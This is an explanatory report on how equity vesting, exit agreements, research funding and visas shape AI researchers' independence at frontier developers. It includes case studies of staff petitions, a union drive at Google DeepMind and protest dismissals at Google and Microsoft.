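Pay at a frontier developer usually combines a salary, an award of shares and sometimes a bonus. The shares vest gradually: under a typical four-year schedule, a fixed portion becomes the researcher's own every month or quarter. Many companies add a cliff, an initial period in which nothing vests, so someone who leaves before it ends gets no shares. The Wall Street Journal reported in December 2025 that OpenAI was dropping its six-month cliff.

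Awards take two main forms. An option lets an employee buy shares later at a price set when the company made the award. A restricted stock unit is a promise of a share, which the employee receives on vesting, paying only tax. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s IPO Price Values Employee Equity Pool at $232.5 Billion* (2026), Anthropic had options on 1.77 billion shares and 1.03 billion restricted units outstanding when it went public in November. The option holders can buy at an average of $2.91 a share, while investors in the offering paid $83.

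Even vested shares are hard to sell while a company is private, because there is no open market and the company usually must approve the buyer. Developers therefore arrange occasional sales, called tender offers, in which investors buy shares from staff. Wilson (2026) reported in *AI liquidity* that OpenAI and Anthropic staff had cashed out $14 billion by June 2026.

A public offering creates an open market for shares, but insiders normally agree to a lock-up, which bars them from selling for some months so that a rush of sales doesn't depress the price. Anthropic's lock-up ends in stages. Fore's *Anthropic’s IPO is set to make the average employee worth over…* (2026) reports that staff other than the founders could sell up to 10% of their stock on the first trading day and can sell another 35% after the company reports its 2026 results. MarketWatch's *The hidden catch in Anthropic's IPO*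 (2026) puts the first-day allowance at 315 million shares, including those of former staff, consultants and some directors. Those shares were worth about $26 billion at the offer price. Canelakes's *'Voluntary, revocable'* (2026) reports that the lock-up lasts up to 180 days for most holders and up to a year for the founders.

### What four developers pay

Companies rarely publish what they pay researchers, so the best figures cover whole workforces. The OpenAI figure below comes from The Wall Street Journal, and those for Google and Meta come from the pay disclosures that American public companies make to shareholders.

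| Developer | Pay per employee | What the figure measures | How staff sell shares |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | About $1.5 million | Average share awards for 2025 | Company-arranged sales |
| Anthropic | About $44 million | Average value of all outstanding awards at the November 2026 offer price | On the stock exchange, as the lock-up ends |
| Google | About $332,000 | Median total pay at Alphabet, its parent, for 2024 | On the stock exchange, as shares vest |
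| Meta | About $417,000 | Median total pay for 2024 | On the stock exchange, as shares vest |

Anthropic's figure is so much higher partly because it adds up several years of awards and values them at a price far above what the shares were worth when staff received most of them. Holdings also vary widely between people. Fore cites an estimate that at least 400 early hires have $100 million or more each, which means less than a tenth of the staff hold at least $40 billion of the $232 billion total.

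The most sought-after researchers earn far more than the typical employee at these companies. *AI's rebellion phase* (Fried, Mills and Curi, 2026) reports that competition in 2025 pushed a few packages into the hundreds of millions of dollars. The New York Times reported that Meta offered Matt Deitke, a 24-year-old researcher, about $250 million over four years. *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent* (Nolan, 2026) compares the market to a professional sports draft.

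### What a researcher loses by leaving halfway

A hypothetical researcher receives 96,000 restricted stock units when a share is worth $10. At that price the award is worth $960,000, and because it vests evenly over 48 months, it adds $240,000 a year to the researcher's salary. Two years later the company goes public at Anthropic's price of $83, and the researcher decides to leave.

- Vested and kept: 96,000 × 24/48 = 48,000 units, worth $3.98 million before tax.
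- Unvested and lost: 96,000 × 24/48 = 48,000 units, also worth $3.98 million.

The researcher gives up about four times what the whole award was originally worth. Staying one more month would bring another 2,000 units, worth $166,000. The rise in the share price has made the researcher rich, but it has also made leaving much more expensive.

Real losses can be larger. If Anthropic's unvested units were spread evenly over its roughly 5,300 employees, each would have about 194,000, worth $16 million. Developers also commonly grant further awards to people they want to keep, each with its own vesting schedule, so there may never be a date when leaving costs nothing.

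How much a researcher loses by leaving depends on the next job. A rival developer can offer a new share award to replace the old one, but a university or a small non-profit almost never can. Shares therefore tie researchers to the industry more tightly than to any one company. A researcher who objects to a single contract can move to a competitor and lose little money, but leaving over an objection to frontier development as a whole means giving up the full award.

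Google DeepMind also has contracts with some of its British staff that bar them from working for a competitor for up to a year after they leave, while the company continues to pay their salary, according to heise online's *Google pays AI employees to do nothing for a year*. The length of the ban depends partly on how important the person is to the company. Such clauses are generally unenforceable in California, where most of the other large American developers are based.

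### OpenAI's exit agreements

Until May 2024, OpenAI could threaten to take away shares that an employee had already earned. Vox reported that month that the company asked departing staff to sign an agreement with a non-disparagement clause, which barred them for life from criticising the company or revealing that the clause existed. Those who refused risked losing all their vested equity and being excluded from future tender offers. Because OpenAI was a private company, exclusion could leave them with no way to sell their shares.

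Daniel Kokotajlo, an AI governance researcher, left OpenAI in April 2024 because he had lost confidence that it would behave responsibly as its models grew more powerful. He refused to sign a non-disparagement agreement, although refusing put his vested equity at risk. He estimated that the equity was worth about $1.7 million and said it made up about 85% of his family's net worth.

After Vox's report, Altman said that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity and that he was embarrassed not to have known about the provision. Vox then published corporate documents, signed by Altman, that gave the company the power to take back vested equity. Within a week of the first report, OpenAI told former employees that it would not cancel their vested shares and released most of them from the non-disparagement clause. Kokotajlo kept his equity, though he had good reason to expect to lose it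 when he refused to sign.

His case shows how much money the threat could cost a former employee, but not how often it kept people quiet. Those who signed could not say so, and outsiders cannot tell whether the agreement silenced them or they would have stayed quiet anyway. The agreement clearly depended on secrecy, since OpenAI abandoned it within days of the public learning about it.

Like OpenAI, Anthropic has used non-disparagement clauses. In July 2024 it acknowledged that some of its severance agreements had included them. It said it was removing them from its standard agreements and would not enforce them against anyone who raised safety concerns.

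### DeepMind's lifelong ban on criticism

Google DeepMind put its ban in the employment contract, so researchers agreed to it when they joined. It became public in autumn 2026 through Sofia Liguori, the engineer who resigned over Google's military work. *The Google Whistleblower Taking on Big Tech Over Its Role in Gaza* (Breese, 2026) reports that Liguori had always been ready to lose her job over her activism. She thought that "being sued by Google is different" but decided to speak anyway.

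Her disclosure led other British staff to check their own contracts, and some found similar clauses. Dozens joined an internal discussion, according to Radar Digital's *Google DeepMind* (2026), which summarises an investigation by The Washington Post. They worried the clauses would lead people to censor themselves, even about risks that matter to the public.

Google responded in early November. An executive told British staff that the company would not enforce the clause against people who criticised it after leaving, and a spokesperson said that new contracts no longer extended the ban beyond employment. The company also said that staff could raise safety concerns through internal channels. But employees wanted the clause removed from existing contracts too, because a company can reverse a promise not to enforce a clause more easily than it can change a signed contract. *DeepMind Employees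 Have Leverage* (Steinhorn, 2026) reports that by 1 December DeepMind was considering amending those contracts.

A confidentiality clause already protects the trade secrets a developer has good reason to keep. A non-disparagement clause can also cover an opinion based entirely on public facts, such as a former engineer's view of Google's Pentagon contract. British law protects some disclosures in the public interest whatever the contract says, but a researcher would have to know in advance whether a particular criticism qualified.

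Liguori looked into other frontier developers' contracts and found none as restrictive as DeepMind's. But this is one former employee's research, and other restrictive terms could still be hidden, as OpenAI's exit agreements were for years. DeepMind and OpenAI both retreated soon after their terms became public, and neither had sued a known critic over them. The clauses probably worked mainly by making people cautious.

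### Compute, unreleased models, publication and visas

Even a researcher who doesn't need the money may be unable to do the same work elsewhere. *The Growing Influence of Industry in AI Research* (Ahmed, Wahed and Thompson, 2023) found that companies built 11% of the largest AI models in 2010 and 96% in 2021.

Employees also use models that the public can't. *Why We Opted Not to Work at the AI Labs* (Frazier, 2026) says that OpenAI's are months ahead of the public frontier. The median researcher there has AI agents doing the equivalent of 3.1 days of work for every day of human labour. Someone who leaves loses that help and no longer knows what the newest systems can do, which makes it harder to give outsiders current warnings.

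The employer also decides what researchers may publish. The Financial Times reported in April 2025 that DeepMind had introduced a six-month embargo on "strategic" papers about generative AI and made approval harder to get. Such rules protect commercial secrets and may sometimes keep dangerous methods from spreading. But scientists build their reputations largely on published work, so researchers who can't publish may find it harder to return to a university.

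Control over publication can also affect what the public learns about AI's harms. WIRED reported in December 2025 that OpenAI had become reluctant to publish economic research unfavorable to AI, and that at least two members of its economics team had left over this. One of them, Tom Cunningham, told colleagues that the team faced a tension between doing rigorous analysis and advocating for the company. OpenAI said it had broadened the team's work to match AI's growing effect on the economy.

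For researchers from abroad, the right to stay in the country may also depend on the job. A person on an H-1B, the main American visa for skilled workers, generally has up to 60 days after a job ends to find another sponsor, change status or leave. That is long enough for someone every developer wants to hire, but may not be for a researcher who is less prominent or whose dismissal has become public. The think tank MacroPolo estimated in 2023 that well over half of the leading AI researchers at American institutions had earned their first degree abroad. Many of them have permanent residence or citizenship, so the share who could lose the right to stay along with their job is much smaller.

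### Industry money in universities and safety organisations

Universities could employ critics who don't depend on developers, but they are losing people to industry. Ahmed and colleagues found that about 70% of new AI PhDs took industry jobs in 2020, up from 21% in 2004. Companies' hiring of AI professors had grown eightfold since 2006. Frazier and a co-author, who chose to stay in academia, describe friends and colleagues leaving Stanford and the University of Texas for AI companies.

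Many AI researchers who stay in universities take money from technology companies. *The Grey Hoodie Project* (Mohamed Abdalla and Moustafa Abdalla, 2021) examined the CVs of 135 computer science professors who worked on AI at Stanford, MIT, Berkeley and Toronto. It established the funding of 83, of whom 48 (58%) had received a grant or fellowship from a large technology company. Of 33 professors who worked on AI ethics, 32 had some financial tie to such a company, counting jobs, internships and sabbaticals as well as grants and fellowships.

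Developers have since added to this funding. In March 2025 OpenAI announced $50 million in grants, computing credits and access to its models for 15 research institutions. Canelakes reports that Anthropic, whose products contribute to AI's effects on the labour market, has committed $200 million to studying and addressing those effects. Without such money, much of this research might not happen, especially where it needs expensive compute.

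Safety organisations often get their money from people who became rich through AI. One of the largest funders is Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, which Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz set up. Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, invested early in Anthropic. *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* (Pollard, 2026) reports that the couple moved their stake to a non-profit in 2025 so as not to profit from it personally. Since 2014, Coefficient Giving has directed more than $8 billion to causes including AI safety, global health and animal welfare.

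Anthropic's employees could soon give far more than that. About half of them take part in its donation programme. The company adds three shares for each one given by a longer-serving employee and one for each given by a newer employee. Canelakes cites an estimate that staff have pledged about $23 billion in stock, which the company would match with another $53 billion at a price of $95 a share. Much of this will go to causes unrelated to AI, and it may arrive slowly because donors can put shares in funds that have no deadline for paying out.

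The founders' promise to give away 80% of their own equity is less certain still. Anthropic's prospectus describes it as voluntary and revocable.

A safety group that hopes for such donations has some reason not to antagonise Anthropic, and a group that holds the company's shares loses money when the price falls. But this pressure doesn't always prevent criticism. The Center for AI Safety organised the November statement against Anthropic after receiving more than $5 million from Open Philanthropy in 2022. Donors who work at a developer may also want outsiders to check it.

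### Whether funding changes what researchers find

Medicine has the best evidence that sponsors can affect results. The Cochrane review *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* (Lundh and colleagues, 2017) combined 75 papers that compared drug and device studies by funder. Company-sponsored studies were 34% more likely to reach conclusions that favoured the sponsor's product. The reviewers did not think ordinary measures of study quality explained the gap.

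AI research has no equally good comparison, partly because it has few standard trials with a clear favourable result. Abdalla and Abdalla argue that technology companies use funding much as tobacco companies once did, to improve their image and influence which questions academics ask. Their survey supports the claim that financial ties are common, but it doesn't show how professors' work changed after they received grants.

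*Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss and colleagues, 2025) compares the research topics of five leading companies and six American universities. It covers 1,178 papers on safety and reliability, drawn from 9,439 papers on generative AI. The companies increasingly concentrated on work done before release, such as alignment and testing, and gave less attention to problems that appear once people use a product, such as bias.

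This pattern matters because the companies hold most of the data on how people use their models, so outsiders can't easily fill the gap. But it also has an innocent explanation. Companies that train models naturally study training, and some of their researchers took the job because they believe alignment is the most important problem.

In *Industry Influence in High-Profile Social Media Research*, Bak-Coleman and colleagues (2026) traced the industry ties of academics who had published on social media in leading journals. About half the papers had authors with disclosable ties through earlier funding, collaboration or employment, and most of these ties went undisclosed. Research with such ties was less likely to focus on the effects of a platform's own features. AI developers, like social media companies, control data that researchers need, so something similar could plausibly happen in AI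 research.

In both cases, companies may simply have funded people who already preferred certain topics. To test whether funding changed researchers' choice of topics, a study would have to follow the same researchers before and after a grant, or compare successful applicants with those who narrowly missed out. A company that only picks researchers whose interests already suit it can still change a field, because the people it funds will publish more than the people it doesn't.

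### Whether wealth makes researchers independent

Money can tie researchers to their employers, but it may also make them more independent. Someone with several million dollars in the bank can resign without worrying about rent, pay for a lawyer and spend years at a non-profit. On this view, the share sales of 2026 should leave many researchers free to say what they think.

As people get richer, each extra dollar matters less to them, so they become more willing to give up pay for other things, which economists call the income effect. But if staying also pays more than it used to, leaving costs more (the substitution effect). Both effects apply to the hypothetical researcher above, who has about $4 million of vested shares and would earn another $4 million by staying two more years. Early hires whose awards have mostly vested should therefore be the freest to dissent, while recent hires with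 large unvested awards may be more tied to their employer than before.

Some evidence supports the optimistic view. Fried and colleagues describe researchers who are among the best paid in the world and openly criticise company strategy. When Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 and publicly attacked its safety practices, several colleagues who still worked there endorsed his concerns. They did so before the public offering, when much of their wealth was still on paper.

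The best-paid researchers are also the hardest to replace, so either their pay or their scarcity could explain why employers tolerate them. Fried and colleagues mostly credit scarcity. They also report that elite researchers get favourable vesting schedules, which lower the cost of leaving for people who already had the most bargaining power. Wealth doesn't protect anyone's job, either. In October OpenAI fired three safety researchers for allegedly mishandling sensitive information, which the researchers dispute.

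The clearest acts of defiance did not depend on great wealth. Kokotajlo risked most of what his family owned, and Liguori spoke while she still thought Google might sue her. Highly paid technology workers have been slow to unionise. Only 3.7% of Americans in computing and mathematical jobs belong to a union, compared with 10% of workers in other jobs, and Steinhorn attributes this partly to good pay and stock options.

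The form of researchers' wealth also affects how closely they are tied to their employer. A Google researcher can sell shares as they vest and invest the money elsewhere, but most of the wealth of Anthropic's staff is still in Anthropic stock. Someone with $44 million in that stock would lose $440,000 if the price fell 1%. An employee whose public criticism frightened investors would lose money, as would their colleagues and any charity they had promised shares to.

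Pollard reports that many Anthropic employees cannot sell or give away most of their shares until spring 2027. If a lack of cash has been keeping people quiet, resignations and open criticism should increase after that, and should increase more among early hires than among people whose awards have barely begun to vest.

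## Petitions, internal persuasion and unions

Researchers who object to a use of their work but don't want to resign can try to change their employer's mind. Physicists on the Manhattan Project, the American programme that built the atomic bomb, tried this twice in the summer of 1945. In June the Nobel laureate James Franck and six colleagues at the project's Chicago laboratory wrote the Franck Report, which proposed that the United States first demonstrate the bomb in a desert or on a barren island. Four senior scientists who advised the government, including Robert Oppenheimer, concluded within days that no demonstration was likely to end the war. In July Leo Szilard, who had helped write the report, gathered about 70 signatures on a petition asking President Truman not to use the bomb unless Japan knew the detailed terms of surrender and had refused them.

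Szilard sent the petition through official channels. The army delivered it to the war secretary's office on 1 August, five days before the bombing of Hiroshima, and Truman almost certainly never saw it. The signatories had little to bargain with, because the army had tested a bomb the day before the date on the petition and no longer needed their help to build one. They also relied on the officials whose plans they opposed to deliver it. Staff at AI developers have run into both problems, though Google employees had more success in 2018.

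### Project Maven

Google joined Project Maven in 2017 and supplied software that picked out objects such as vehicles in drone footage. The company said the software flagged images for people to review and was only for non-offensive uses. Many employees learned of the contract in early 2018 and wrote to Pichai, asking him to cancel it and to promise that neither Google nor its contractors would ever build warfare technology. According to The Next Web's *In 2018, 4,000 Google employees killed a Pentagon contract*, 4,000 employees signed. That was about one in twenty of Alphabet's roughly 85,000 employees at the time. About a dozen employees resigned.

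On 1 June Diane Greene, who ran Google's cloud business, told staff that the company would not renew the contract when it ran out in 2019. A week later Pichai published the AI principles, which included the pledge on weapons and surveillance. The staff got most of their first demand, although Google finished the work it had already agreed to, and only part of their second, since the principles allowed other military work.

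The protest probably caused the decision. Greene reportedly told staff that Google would not choose to take on Maven now, because the backlash had been terrible for the company. Bad press and the fear of losing recruits also mattered, but both came largely from the protest. Google also gave up little revenue. Leaked emails suggested the work might eventually bring in $250 million a year, less than 0.2% of Alphabet's revenue in 2018.

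Palantir took over much of the work, which led to the targeting platform that the United States used in Iran.

The new principles had some effect beyond Maven. In October 2018 Google withdrew from the competition for a Pentagon cloud contract worth up to $10 billion, saying it could not be sure the work would fit its principles. But it also said it lacked some government certifications the contract required, so the principles may not have been decisive.

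A DeepMind researcher told Nolan (2026), in *UK-based Google DeepMind workers vote to unionize over military AI contracts*, that staff leverage had never been very direct. The researcher said it came from pointing out a problem and making a controversial project not worth continuing.

### Alex Turner's campaign at Google DeepMind

Turner's attempt to stop Google's 2026 Pentagon deal relied less on the number of people involved. *Why I Left Google DeepMind* traces it to January, when Department of Homeland Security officers killed at least two people. Turner wanted Google to stop selling cloud services to parts of the department, but the company had already ignored a large petition on the subject. He thought it would also ignore a sit-in, a strike or the resignation of 100 ordinary research engineers, but might listen if ten very hard-to-replace people were ready to leave. He then decided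 that one such person might be enough.

That person was Jeff Dean, then Google's chief scientist and a co-leader of the Gemini project, who had publicly condemned one of the killings. Turner messaged him in February. Dean suggested writing to Pichai, Hassabis and Thomas Kurian, the head of Google Cloud. Turner did, and none of them replied, but Dean agreed to have lunch with him a few weeks later.

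#### The petition and the court brief

By late February, Turner's attention had shifted to the Pentagon's demand for "all lawful uses" terms. On 26 February, the day before Anthropic's deadline, he posted a message in a DeepMind discussion channel urging the industry to stand with Anthropic. More than 125 colleagues reacted with a heart. Turner believed Google disapproved of organising through large internal channels, so he noted their names and contacted them privately. With a few friends, he collected about 250 signatures from DeepMind and Google Research in a day or two.

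Turner addressed the petition to Dean to show him that colleagues would support him if he confronted Pichai. Turner has not published the full text, but The New York Times reported parts of it. He later regretted asking for protection from surveillance only for Americans. This request matched Anthropic's red line, but he thought he had conceded too much before any negotiation began.

Turner also looked for support outside Google. At a conference in Paris that week, he asked the computer scientist Stuart Russell, a leading campaigner against autonomous weapons, to speak out. According to Turner, Russell agreed to seek a statement from the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI and promised a poll of its members, but neither appeared. The association's interim director told Turner that it would have to act after Anthropic's deadline, and later stopped replying.

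The court brief had a more visible effect. In March the non-profit Protect Democracy organised an amicus brief (a submission from people who are not parties to a case) supporting Anthropic's lawsuit. Eighteen people at DeepMind signed it, and Turner says he recruited eight of them. He also asked Dean, who signed, breaking publicly with Google's silence. Turner sent Google's lawyers several memos in favour of the company filing its own brief, but Google, unlike Microsoft, did not file one.

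The New York Times reported on 18 March that some Pentagon officials were reluctant to rely on Google because it had dropped Maven. The employees' signatures on the brief had added to the worry that Google might pull out again. Staff can therefore affect a deal by making the customer doubt the supplier, even if they don't persuade their own executives. But in this case the doubt delayed the deal by a few weeks at most.

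#### The contract proposal

Turner wanted Dean to have something specific to ask for, since Pichai might otherwise defuse an objection with vague promises. Turner took holiday to write a 25-page proposal. It ruled out autonomous targeting without human control and the untargeted profiling of people, but allowed uses such as missile defence. It also included a seven-member review body to advise on government contracts.

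The chief scientist would appoint the review body's members, two of whom would come from Google Cloud. Nobody could review a deal they had worked on, and a review could delay a contract by at most ten days. The company's leaders could overrule the body, but a yearly report to all AI staff would reveal that they had done so. They could also dissolve it after giving notice and disclosing any unresolved breaches.

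Under the proposal, executives would have given up secrecy but very little authority, which made it easier to accept than a veto. Turner also included some provisions he expected to trade away, such as a right to take a dispute to Alphabet's board. He says a lawyer with expertise in military AI called the draft "actually pretty good". Its main weakness was that it depended entirely on the chief scientist choosing good members. Turner accepts that the Pentagon would have rejected the terms, and he hoped Google would then have walked away.

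At the lunch on 17 March, Turner suggested that Dean head the review body, but Dean did not take up the idea. Turner has not disclosed the rest of their conversation. Several other senior employees had signalled that they would join Dean if he took a stand, but Turner didn't want the plan to depend on them. He thought Pichai could break up a larger group by offering some of its members retention bonuses.

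On 1 April Turner sent the proposal directly to Hassabis, who told him to have two senior policy staff assess it. One of them referred him to more junior colleagues, who seemed enthusiastic but said an answer would take months. Turner offered to fly from San Francisco to London to answer questions and got no reply. Throughout March, senior managers had assured him that Google would never accept an "all lawful uses" deal. He had sent some of them a memo explaining why he expected Google to accept one. Google signed such a deal in late April.

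#### What the campaign can and cannot show

The public record confirms the petition, Dean's signature on the brief, and the Pentagon's hesitation. Turner is the only source for the lunch, the managers' assurances, the exchanges with Hassabis and his staff, and how the proposal was received. He acknowledges that there may have been a reason for the silence that he never learned.

Turner infers that Dean never threatened to resign, reasoning that such a threat would have won at least some binding limits in the contract. But Dean may have threatened to leave and failed, or may have pressed privately for terms that the Pentagon refused. Turner's larger claim, that Dean could have stopped the deal, is also untested. Google would plausibly have done a great deal to keep him, but it also had to consider what the government had just done to Anthropic.

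Turner left on 9 June without another job and published his account in July. In it he accused Dean, Hassabis and others of failing to honour a pledge they had signed in 2018 not to support lethal autonomous weapons. On 5 August he added that Dean had since left Google. Turner welcomed this as consistent with the pledge, but noted that no public information connected the departure to the Pentagon deal. Dean left more than three months after Google signed the deal, so the departure doesn't show what effect a threat to resign before the signing would have had.

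Google has defended the contract. Its spokeswoman Jenn Crider said in April that Google was "proud" to be one of many companies supporting national security, according to Bot Mutiny's *Google DeepMind Staff Ask UK Arbitration Body to Trigger Union Ballot* (2026). *Google Defends Pentagon AI Deal After Employee Protest* (Miller, 2026) reports that Kent Walker, the president of global affairs, defended the contract to staff that month. Hassabis argues that companies need to work with governments so that democratic values prevail, and that he can do more for safety if he has a part in the decisions.

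Turner replies that Hassabis held such a seat during the negotiations and still got no binding limit on the Pentagon. He concedes that Hassabis's presence may have prevented something worse. Google also says it weighs a project's benefits against its harms, but Turner objects that it can't do this for uses it never learns about. That objection is strongest for classified work. Turner concludes that society cannot rely on principled individuals to stand firm and needs binding contracts, independent auditors and eventually legislation.

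### The April letter and "Pacing the Frontier"

The larger protest at Google came just before the signing. More than 580 employees, including over 20 directors and vice-presidents, urged Pichai to refuse classified military work, according to The Next Web's *Google's AI researchers told management to refuse classified military work*. AFP's *600 Google staff urge CEO to reject classified military AI contract* (2026) puts the number at 600. The signatories wrote that AI systems "can centralize power" and "do make mistakes", as quoted in Bloomberg's *Google Staff Urge Pichai to Refuse Classified Military AI Work* (2026).

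The letter demanded a ban on all classified contracts, which was simpler and broader than Turner's demand. He signed it even though he didn't think that was the right place to draw the line. A simple demand is easier for hundreds of people to support but harder for executives to compromise on. The letter asked for a full ban because, it argued, Google couldn't enforce a narrower limit on a network it couldn't see.

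Alphabet now has about 190,000 employees, so roughly 0.3% of them signed the 2026 letter, compared with about 5% in 2018. This comparison exaggerates the decline in opposition, because the Maven letter circulated for months, while the 2026 letter became public on the day that news of the signed deal broke. Many of the 2026 signatories were also AI researchers, whom Google would find harder to replace than the average employee. But they were at a serious disadvantage because they were trying to halt a negotiation that was nearly finished. The Maven protesters wanted Google to cancel a contract that was due to run out in 2019 anyway, so the company could largely satisfy them by not renewing it.

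A company that is petitioned alone can also reply that a competitor will do the work instead. Curi reports that more than 1,000 employees of companies including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google backed a petition called "Pacing the Frontier". Joint action could in principle answer the objection about competitors, because all the companies would face the same demand from their own staff. Curi treats the petition as a sign of researchers' influence but does not connect any company's decision to it.

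### Changes at OpenAI

OpenAI's staff say they have changed their employer's approach to politics. Besides Brockman's cancelled donation, they point to the company's growing willingness to work with state lawmakers. OpenAI backed a transparency bill in Illinois and, at the last moment, a bill in California on independent audits of AI developers. One person close to the Trump administration complained to Curi that researchers had "neutered" the company in Washington. A White House official disagreed and called OpenAI an incredible partner.

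An OpenAI investor told Axios that AI chief executives must put safety first and embrace regulation if they want to keep their best researchers. If executives share this view, staff can influence policy without organising, because management will try to anticipate what would make them leave.

OpenAI instead credits what it sees in its own technology. Sources close to the companies told Curi that public hostility to AI had grown and some regulation seemed inevitable, so executives had more to gain from shaping the rules than from fighting them. All of these pressures increased during 2026 and pushed in the same direction, so their effects are very hard to separate. The donation is the better evidence for staff influence, because researchers had criticised that particular political group and Brockman then dropped the payment.

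OpenAI gave up little revenue by supporting either bill. It also showed that it would tolerate only limited dissent when it fired three safety researchers in October, though it denies firing them for speaking out.

Curi also reports that researchers complicated Anthropic's attempts to reach a deal with the Pentagon. Their influence is hard to measure there too, because Amodei himself defended the two red lines.

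### The DeepMind union

Google can ignore a petition indefinitely, but British law can require it to negotiate with a union. The campaign for a union at DeepMind began after Google dropped its weapons pledge in February 2025. In spring 2026, members of the Communication Workers Union (CWU) at DeepMind voted 98% in favour of seeking recognition, the right to negotiate on behalf of a group of employees. Only CWU members took part, according to Nolan, and the union has not said how many there were. Some headlines nevertheless described it as a vote by DeepMind's workers.

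The CWU and a second union, Unite, wrote to Google in early May. They asked it to stop the American and Israeli militaries from using its AI, restore the weapons pledge, set up an independent ethics body, and give each employee the right to refuse a project on moral grounds. One researcher told Nolan that staff hoped for a say in ethics reviews or product releases, or even a place on Alphabet's board.

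CWU's *Google AI Workers to Enter Union Recognition Talks* (2026) reports that on 19 May Google refused to recognise the unions voluntarily but offered talks through Acas, the state-backed conciliation service. This opened 20 working days of negotiation, which the two sides could extend, according to Reuters' *Google rejects UK union recognition but offers talks via conciliation body* (2026). The talks failed. The CWU's John Chadfield said management had left them to human resources staff, who treated them as a "box-ticking exercise". Google DeepMind says it acted in good faith and listened to employees on both sides.

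On 12 November the unions applied to the Central Arbitration Committee, an independent tribunal that can order an employer to recognise a union. According to Bot Mutiny's summary of a WIRED report, the application covers roughly 1,000 people in product-focused roles. Steinhorn puts the figure at 1,200. If the two sides can't agree which jobs belong to the bargaining unit, the group that the union would represent, the committee decides, and this may settle the difference.

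#### How a ballot would work

The application arrived two weeks after new rules took effect. *Statutory Recognition*, the official guide, explains that the committee can recognise a union without a ballot if more than half the unit are already members. If it calls a ballot, the union needs a majority of those who vote. Previously the union's supporters also had to make up at least 40% of the whole unit. If 600 people voted in a unit of 1,200, the union would have needed 480 votes under the old rules, but would need only 301 under the new ones. The organisers still hope that more than half the unit will vote, and Google would find it harder to dismiss a result with that turnout.

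A defeat would prevent the union from trying again soon, because once the committee accepts an application, the same union cannot apply again for substantially the same group for three years. That is a long wait at a company where most contracts and products change within a year.

The same law gave unions a right to enter workplaces to recruit. Shortly afterwards, Google agreed to let a different union, Prospect, meet staff in its British offices (Stan, 2026, *Google opens its UK offices to union recruiters*). Google has more than 7,000 employees in Britain, and Prospect wants a say over pay, flexible working and how the company introduces AI. The agreement suggests that Google doesn't object to all contact with unions, but it doesn't directly concern the military contracts.

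#### Whether bargaining can cover military contracts

Google's legal argument, DeepMind employees told Steinhorn, is that staff could negotiate only over matters such as holiday pay and hours, not over which contracts the company accepts. In May the company had said it was declining to bargain on "pay, hours and holiday", according to Alliance News' *Google rejects DeepMind UK staff move to unionise, offers talks* (2026).

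Google appears to be right about what the law can compel. According to the official guide, statutory bargaining covers only pay, hours and holidays, though consultation on training is also required. The two sides may agree to discuss other subjects, but Google can refuse. If the union won the ballot, Google would therefore still not have to negotiate over the Pentagon contract.

A recognised union could still put pressure on Google by withholding agreement on pay until the company discussed ethics, or by organising a strike. British law protects strikers only if their dispute is mainly about matters such as terms of employment, working conditions or how the employer allocates work. A demand for the right to refuse certain projects fits that description better than a demand that Google cancel a contract. The union may therefore find it easier to protect individual employees from having to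 do military work than to stop Google from doing it.

Some staff think a strike would be very effective. Sofia Liguori, who took part in the union campaign before she resigned, argues that Gemini needs constant maintenance and that Google could not withstand a stoppage. Biddle reports that she had stopped working on her own the day after the Pentagon deal became public, using sick leave and holiday. But much of the Gemini workforce is in the United States and would not belong to the British unit. A London strike would be most effective if it included specialists whom colleagues in California could not quickly replace.

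The organisers think the campaign has already made managers more cautious. They told Steinhorn that DeepMind had earlier tried to discourage support by calling unions undemocratic, but had been "timid" towards the union since Liguori revealed the company's lifelong ban on criticism. The ballot had not taken place by early December, but staff expected it in the coming months. The organisers hope that employees of OpenAI and Anthropic in Britain will copy the method.

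### Dismissals at Google and Microsoft

Employees who physically disrupt work take a much greater risk than those who sign a letter. In April 2024 Google employees held sit-ins at offices in New York and California against Project Nimbus, a $1.2 billion contract for Google and Amazon to provide cloud services to the Israeli government. Police arrested nine people. Google fired 28 employees the next day and eventually fired about 50. It said they had blocked colleagues from working and that it had confirmed each person's involvement, but the organisers said some of those fired had only watched. The dismissed workers filed a complaint with the American labour regulator, and Google kept the contract.

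Microsoft also punished protesters, but it later made a concession. Current and former employees had campaigned for more than a year against its sales to the Israeli military and interrupted its executives' speeches. In May 2025 Microsoft said a review had found no evidence of its technology harming people in Gaza, though it admitted it could not see what customers did on their own servers. In August protesters occupied a plaza at its headquarters and then the office of its president, Brad Smith. Microsoft fired four employees, saying they had seriously broken its policies and created safety concerns.

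On 6 August, The Guardian and two partner outlets reported that an Israeli intelligence unit was storing recordings of Palestinians' phone calls on Microsoft's cloud. Microsoft ordered an outside review. On 25 September Smith announced that the company had found evidence supporting parts of the report and had withdrawn some storage and AI services from a unit of the Israeli defence ministry. Microsoft's other work for the Israeli military continued. The intelligence unit had reportedly planned to move the data to Amazon.

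Smith credited The Guardian's reporting, not the protests. The timing supports him, because a year of protest had produced only a review that cleared Microsoft, while the company changed its position within seven weeks of the new evidence. However, the reporting relied partly on leaked documents and sources inside Microsoft, so employees may have contributed more by informing outsiders than by confronting executives. The protests also kept attention on the issue and may have made the report harder to ignore.

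Microsoft also had a written rule against using its technology for the mass surveillance of civilians. Once journalists produced evidence of a breach, the company had to act on it, dispute it or abandon the rule. Google had already removed its comparable pledge, so its staff could not argue that the Pentagon deal broke it. This gives the DeepMind union a good reason to want the pledge back, even though Google could delete it again.

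### Comparing the cases

The share of staff in the table is approximate, and covers only those who signed or took part in public.

| Case | Demand | Share of staff | Timing | Result | Other explanations of the result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Project Maven, 2018 | End the contract and never build weapons | About 5% of Alphabet | During the contract, before renewal | Google did not renew, and pledged not to build AI for weapons | Bad press; the contract was small |
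| Google sit-ins, 2024 | End Project Nimbus | Well under 0.1% of Alphabet | About three years into the contract | About 50 dismissals; contract kept | Google says it punished disruption |
| Microsoft protests, 2025 | End sales to the Israeli military | Small; no reliable count | During the contract | Dismissals, then partial withdrawal from one unit | The Guardian's evidence; an existing rule on surveillance |
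| Turner's campaign, 2026 | Binding limits on military use | About 250 people in two research divisions | Two months before signing | Dean backed Anthropic in court; Google signed anyway | Fear of government retaliation; rivals had agreed |
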